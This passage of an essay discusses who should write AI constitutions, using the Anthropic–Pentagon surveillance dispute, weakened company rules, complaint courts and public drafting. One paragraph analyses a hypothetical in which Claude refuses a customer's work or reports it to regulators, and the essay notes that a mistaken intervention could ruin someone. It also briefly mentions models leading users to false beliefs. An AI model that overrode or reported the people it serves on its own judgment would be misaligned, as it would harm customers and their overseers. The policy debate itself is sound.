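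The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk to operations even if it intends no sabotage. An officer in the middle of an operation can hardly wait for two sets of lawyers to decide whether a search counts as mass surveillance.

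They might well disagree, because much of the dispute is over what that phrase means. The Pentagon does not count buying commercial data as surveillance, so Parnell could sincerely promise to obey the law while his colleagues did what worried Amodei. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, from the privacy group EPIC, cites *New York Times* reporting that the talks collapsed because the government wanted to analyse bulk commercial data, such as Americans' locations and web browsing. This account suggests that "any lawful use" had a practical meaning and that Anthropic's objection was not hypothetical.

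Two courts have ruled on the government's response, under different statutes. In California, Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic that summer. She and Anthropic both accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it liked, and she said the wider question of policy was not hers to answer. But she held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record the government offered to justify its actions "slim".

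The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that officials considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

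On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

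A customer can ignore a contract but cannot easily talk a well-trained model out of a refusal, which is the main reason to put a norm into training. Katsas's reasoning is a problem for value specifications because the majority treated the supplier's power to design the model this way as a reason to distrust the supplier. Anthropic's published constitution covers its general-access models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it, so it is unclear how much of it applies to the military version.

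### How company rules weaken

Neither Google nor Anthropic abandoned its rule, but others supplied what each had refused. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI had already reached its own agreement at about the time Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic (Laperruque, 2026, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*). OpenAI says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, but if the ban uses the Pentagon's definition, it does little to restrict purchased data.

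Companies that refuse a job on principle seldom prevent it, because the customer needs only one willing supplier. Suppose nine companies could each do the job, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all nine refuse is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Refusals can still make the job slower, more expensive or worse, especially if the best supplier refuses.

Real companies also watch each other. One refusal might encourage a second, and in March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. But their managers could also see the financial risk of refusing, because Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A customer as powerful as the Pentagon can therefore weaken a rule at companies it never threatens.

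Commercial interest usually weakens company rules more quietly. OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company removed those words in January 2024, in a rewrite that it presented as making the policy clearer, and the news site The Intercept noticed the change. Google promised in 2018 not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. In the accompanying blog post, Google wrote about democracies leading in AI but did not mention that it had dropped them.

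| Company rule | Year set | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google withholds face search for strangers | By 2011 | Google kept it; FindFace and Clearview offered the service |
| Google rules out AI for weapons and some surveillance | 2018 | Google removed the promise in 2025 |
| Amazon stops selling face recognition to police | 2020 | Amazon extended the ban indefinitely in 2021; Clearview kept selling |
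| Facebook stops recognising faces in users' photos | 2021 | Its parent company brought face recognition back in 2024 to detect scam advertisements |
| OpenAI rules out military uses | By 2023 | OpenAI removed the words in 2024 |
| Anthropic rules out mass domestic surveillance by the Pentagon | By March 2025 | Anthropic kept it; the Pentagon turned to other suppliers |

These cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, so they cannot show how often company rules fail. They suggest that companies keep narrow rules about a single product more easily than broad promises about whole fields of business. Google gave up little when it withheld what would have been the first face search product in a market that was still developing. By 2025, military and security work was worth a great deal to the company.

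Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise their rules. A ban on all military use would stop a model from helping an army doctor, and Facebook's new use of face recognition protects celebrities from fraudsters who use their faces. The earlier calculation about early norms assumed that a company could correct its mistakes quickly, which requires some freedom to change the text. But when nobody explains a change, the public cannot tell whether the company corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure.

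### What makes them last

Publishing rules at least lets outsiders notice when a company changes them, as The Intercept did. In the United States, it can also give a regulator something to enforce, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The maker of the photo app Ever told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but it was already on for most of them. In 2021, the commission made the company delete the models it had built from those pictures. Vague statements of value are much harder to enforce this way, because it would be hard to prove that a company had lied about caring for human dignity.

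Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic because it had publicly criticised the government. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that she did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. A company that refuses the same work without publicly criticising the government may therefore have a weaker claim.

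A contract binds a customer more directly than a published document does. The Pentagon could still demand a change to its contract with Anthropic, but it had to do so openly, which is how the public learned of the disagreement. However, outsiders cannot enforce such a contract and usually cannot read it. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, objects to a few powerful people deciding in closed negotiations how exposed Americans are to surveillance.

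Turning a norm into law does most to solve the problem of rivals, because a law binds companies that never agreed with the norm. The Illinois Act applied to Clearview, which had made no promises to anyone. But a law needs regulators who can collect fines from a foreign company, and legislators willing to restrain their own government. A bill to limit government purchases of personal data was still pending in Congress in July 2026.

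### By what authority

Developers have a good claim to act first because they know their systems and can change them quickly. Some response is also unavoidable. When Sam pastes in Dana's posts and asks what illness she has, the model must answer, refuse or do something in between, and the law gives little guidance. If the developer set no norm, the response would depend on the model's training data.

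None of this gives a developer a mandate. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that an AI constitution does not come from a democratic process in which the governed consent to it. The word "constitution" may mislead people, since a company's employees write most of the text, with some outside advice. A newspaper also chooses its own values, but it does not hold millions of private conversations a day in which people ask for help with their marriages and health. An AI model can, and it can repeat one mistake about privacy in all of them.

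Private interest makes this worse, because a company will more easily notice interests that cost it nothing to protect, and it can use an early rule to discourage a stricter one. In 2015, nine privacy groups walked out of government-sponsored talks on a voluntary code for face recognition because industry representatives would not accept even the principle that companies should get consent before identifying a stranger in public. Years of such talks had produced no law. EFF similarly complains that, on surveillance, Congress has left Americans dependent on "the whims of private companies".

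It is less clear that company rules cause legislators to delay. Congress had failed to restrict data purchases well before Anthropic's refusal, and the dispute drew far more attention to the subject. An early company rule can fill a gap that lawmakers would have left anyway. Company rules are probably most likely to displace legislation when they satisfy the public just enough to remove the pressure for a law.

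How much authority a developer needs also depends on what it wants the model to do. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, imagine Claude preparing groundwater reports for a chemical manufacturer and discovering that the company is falsifying them while a town's water is contaminated. Claude could comply under protest, refuse to file the reports, or alert regulators and residents. Refusing resembles a supplier's ordinary freedom to decline work. Reporting a customer to the authorities intervenes in other people's affairs, and a mistaken accusation could ruin someone. A company therefore needs a better justification for training a model to intervene than to refuse, even when the harm is the same.

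Governments cannot simply take over the drafting of AI constitutions, at least in the United States. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the more expressive parts of these documents. A law requiring every AI constitution to reject "wokeness", for example, would probably fail because it would dictate a company's political opinions. Practical provisions, such as how a model should describe its legal advice, are easier to regulate. Lawmakers could regulate what a company's model does and require the company to publish its constitution. The government can also refuse to buy a model whose values it dislikes, and nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

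### A court for users' complaints

Darmon and Reed want developers to set up something like a supreme court for their specifications. A user who objected to an answer would press a button and write a few sentences. The model could also flag a case if it was unclear how a rule applied. An AI system would then sort the complaints by whether the rules were ambiguous, whether earlier rulings had settled the point, and whether resolving it would matter to many users. It could also wait until a minimum number of people had raised the same issue.

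A court of perhaps five to seven full-time employees would choose which cases to hear. Its members would investigate the cases themselves instead of listening to opposing lawyers, and outsiders could submit written arguments. The court would publish its reasons, and the developer would train later models on the rulings and let current models consult them. The rulings would give a specification's broad standards the published precedents they now lack.

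The closest existing body is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and Darmon and Reed blame narrow rulings, part-time members and a structure that let Meta reject many of its recommendations. They would therefore put the new court inside the company, where it could change how the model is trained. But this would also make the court less independent. Judges employed by Anthropic might rule freely on poetry or medical advice, but would find it harder to rule against a feature that brings in much of the company's revenue.

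Dana could not use this court because she would never see Sam's conversation. Users who did not notice they had been harmed would not press the button either, and the people in Anthropic's study who apparently adopted false beliefs tended to rate those conversations highly. Requiring a minimum number of complaints would filter out the rarest and newest harms, as Clio's minimum group size can. Flags from the model itself are more promising, because they could bring Dana's case to the court without a complaint from anyone. But the model would have to detect that Dana had an interest at stake, and it would flag nothing if it was confidently wrong. Outside groups could speak for people like Dana only after the court had accepted a case.

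### Drafting and choosing in public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried drafting an AI constitution with the public in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on short statements about how an AI model should behave and to add their own. The organisers supplied 21 examples, and participants contributed more than 1,000 statements and cast over 38,000 votes through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. The organisers kept statements that had support across the groups, combined similar ones, wrote a constitution from the results, and trained a small model on it.

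The public text shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own but emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and performed about as well at language and mathematics, so public drafting need not produce a worse model. Darmon and Reed nonetheless consider the experiment an example of how hard it is to get usable guidance by asking people to agree on broad principles, and suggest asking them about particular cases instead.

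Letting people add their own statements means someone may raise an interest that had gone unnoticed, which a fixed questionnaire doesn't allow. If one person in 500 would think of it unprompted, the chance that at least one person in a group of 1,000 does is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. But the statement then needs broad support from people who have never considered the problem. A process that looks for agreement is good at finding values that people already share, but is likely to discard an unusual remark that proves right ten years later. Organisers could keep those remarks in a separate list and check them against later complaints with very little effort.

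A citizens' council would instead choose one of several complete constitutions submitted by developers, universities or civic groups. Its members, ordinary people chosen by lot to resemble the population, could spend several weekends questioning experts and comparing how models trained on each text answered the same requests. Ireland used a similar body of 99 citizens and a chair to consider abortion, among other subjects, before a referendum changed its constitution in 2018. That body had public authority because parliament created it, so a council that a developer convened and could dismiss would have much less.

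Council members would have more time to think than people voting online, and might come to care about Dana after hearing how her remarks could be combined. But a council of 100 has only about an 18% chance of including someone who would spot an interest that one person in 500 notices. It would also choose among finished texts, so it could protect an unfamiliar interest only if a drafter had thought of it. Councils are probably better suited to what Hart called unsettled aims, such as how much of Dana's privacy to give up for a frightened friend's peace of mind.

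### A national constitution

A country could instead adopt its own constitution for AI models. Every model offered there would have to respect the minimum protections in existing law. The constitution would add principles for situations the law does not address, and developers could write their own norms as long as these did not weaken it. Legislators would debate the constitution in public, and courts could interpret it, which answers the complaint that nobody voted for Anthropic's values.

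Judging by McMullan and Frazier's argument, such a text in the United States would probably have to govern what models do, because forcing companies to copy it into their own documents would invite a First Amendment challenge. A more basic difficulty is that the rule most needed in the Pentagon dispute would restrict the government, and a government that buys location data in bulk has little reason to write it. Developers who sell worldwide would also face many national texts, some written by governments that regard criticism as a crime.

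Legislators would rarely hear about an interest that nobody had voiced. A general clause could still protect it later, much as Chile's constitutional amendment on brain activity protected Senator Girardi's recordings. A clause forbidding models from combining harmless facts about a person to infer something sensitive might help Dana in the same way, provided she found out what Sam had done and could afford to sue.

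All four procedures depend on someone to raise the problem, whether a user, a drafter, a voter or a plaintiff. Hesse's data protection commissioner was supposed to look for problems without waiting for a complaint, though he did not always find them. An official with access to a developer's usage data and a duty to look for injured bystanders could find Dana's case before she did, but none of the proposed bodies has such an official.
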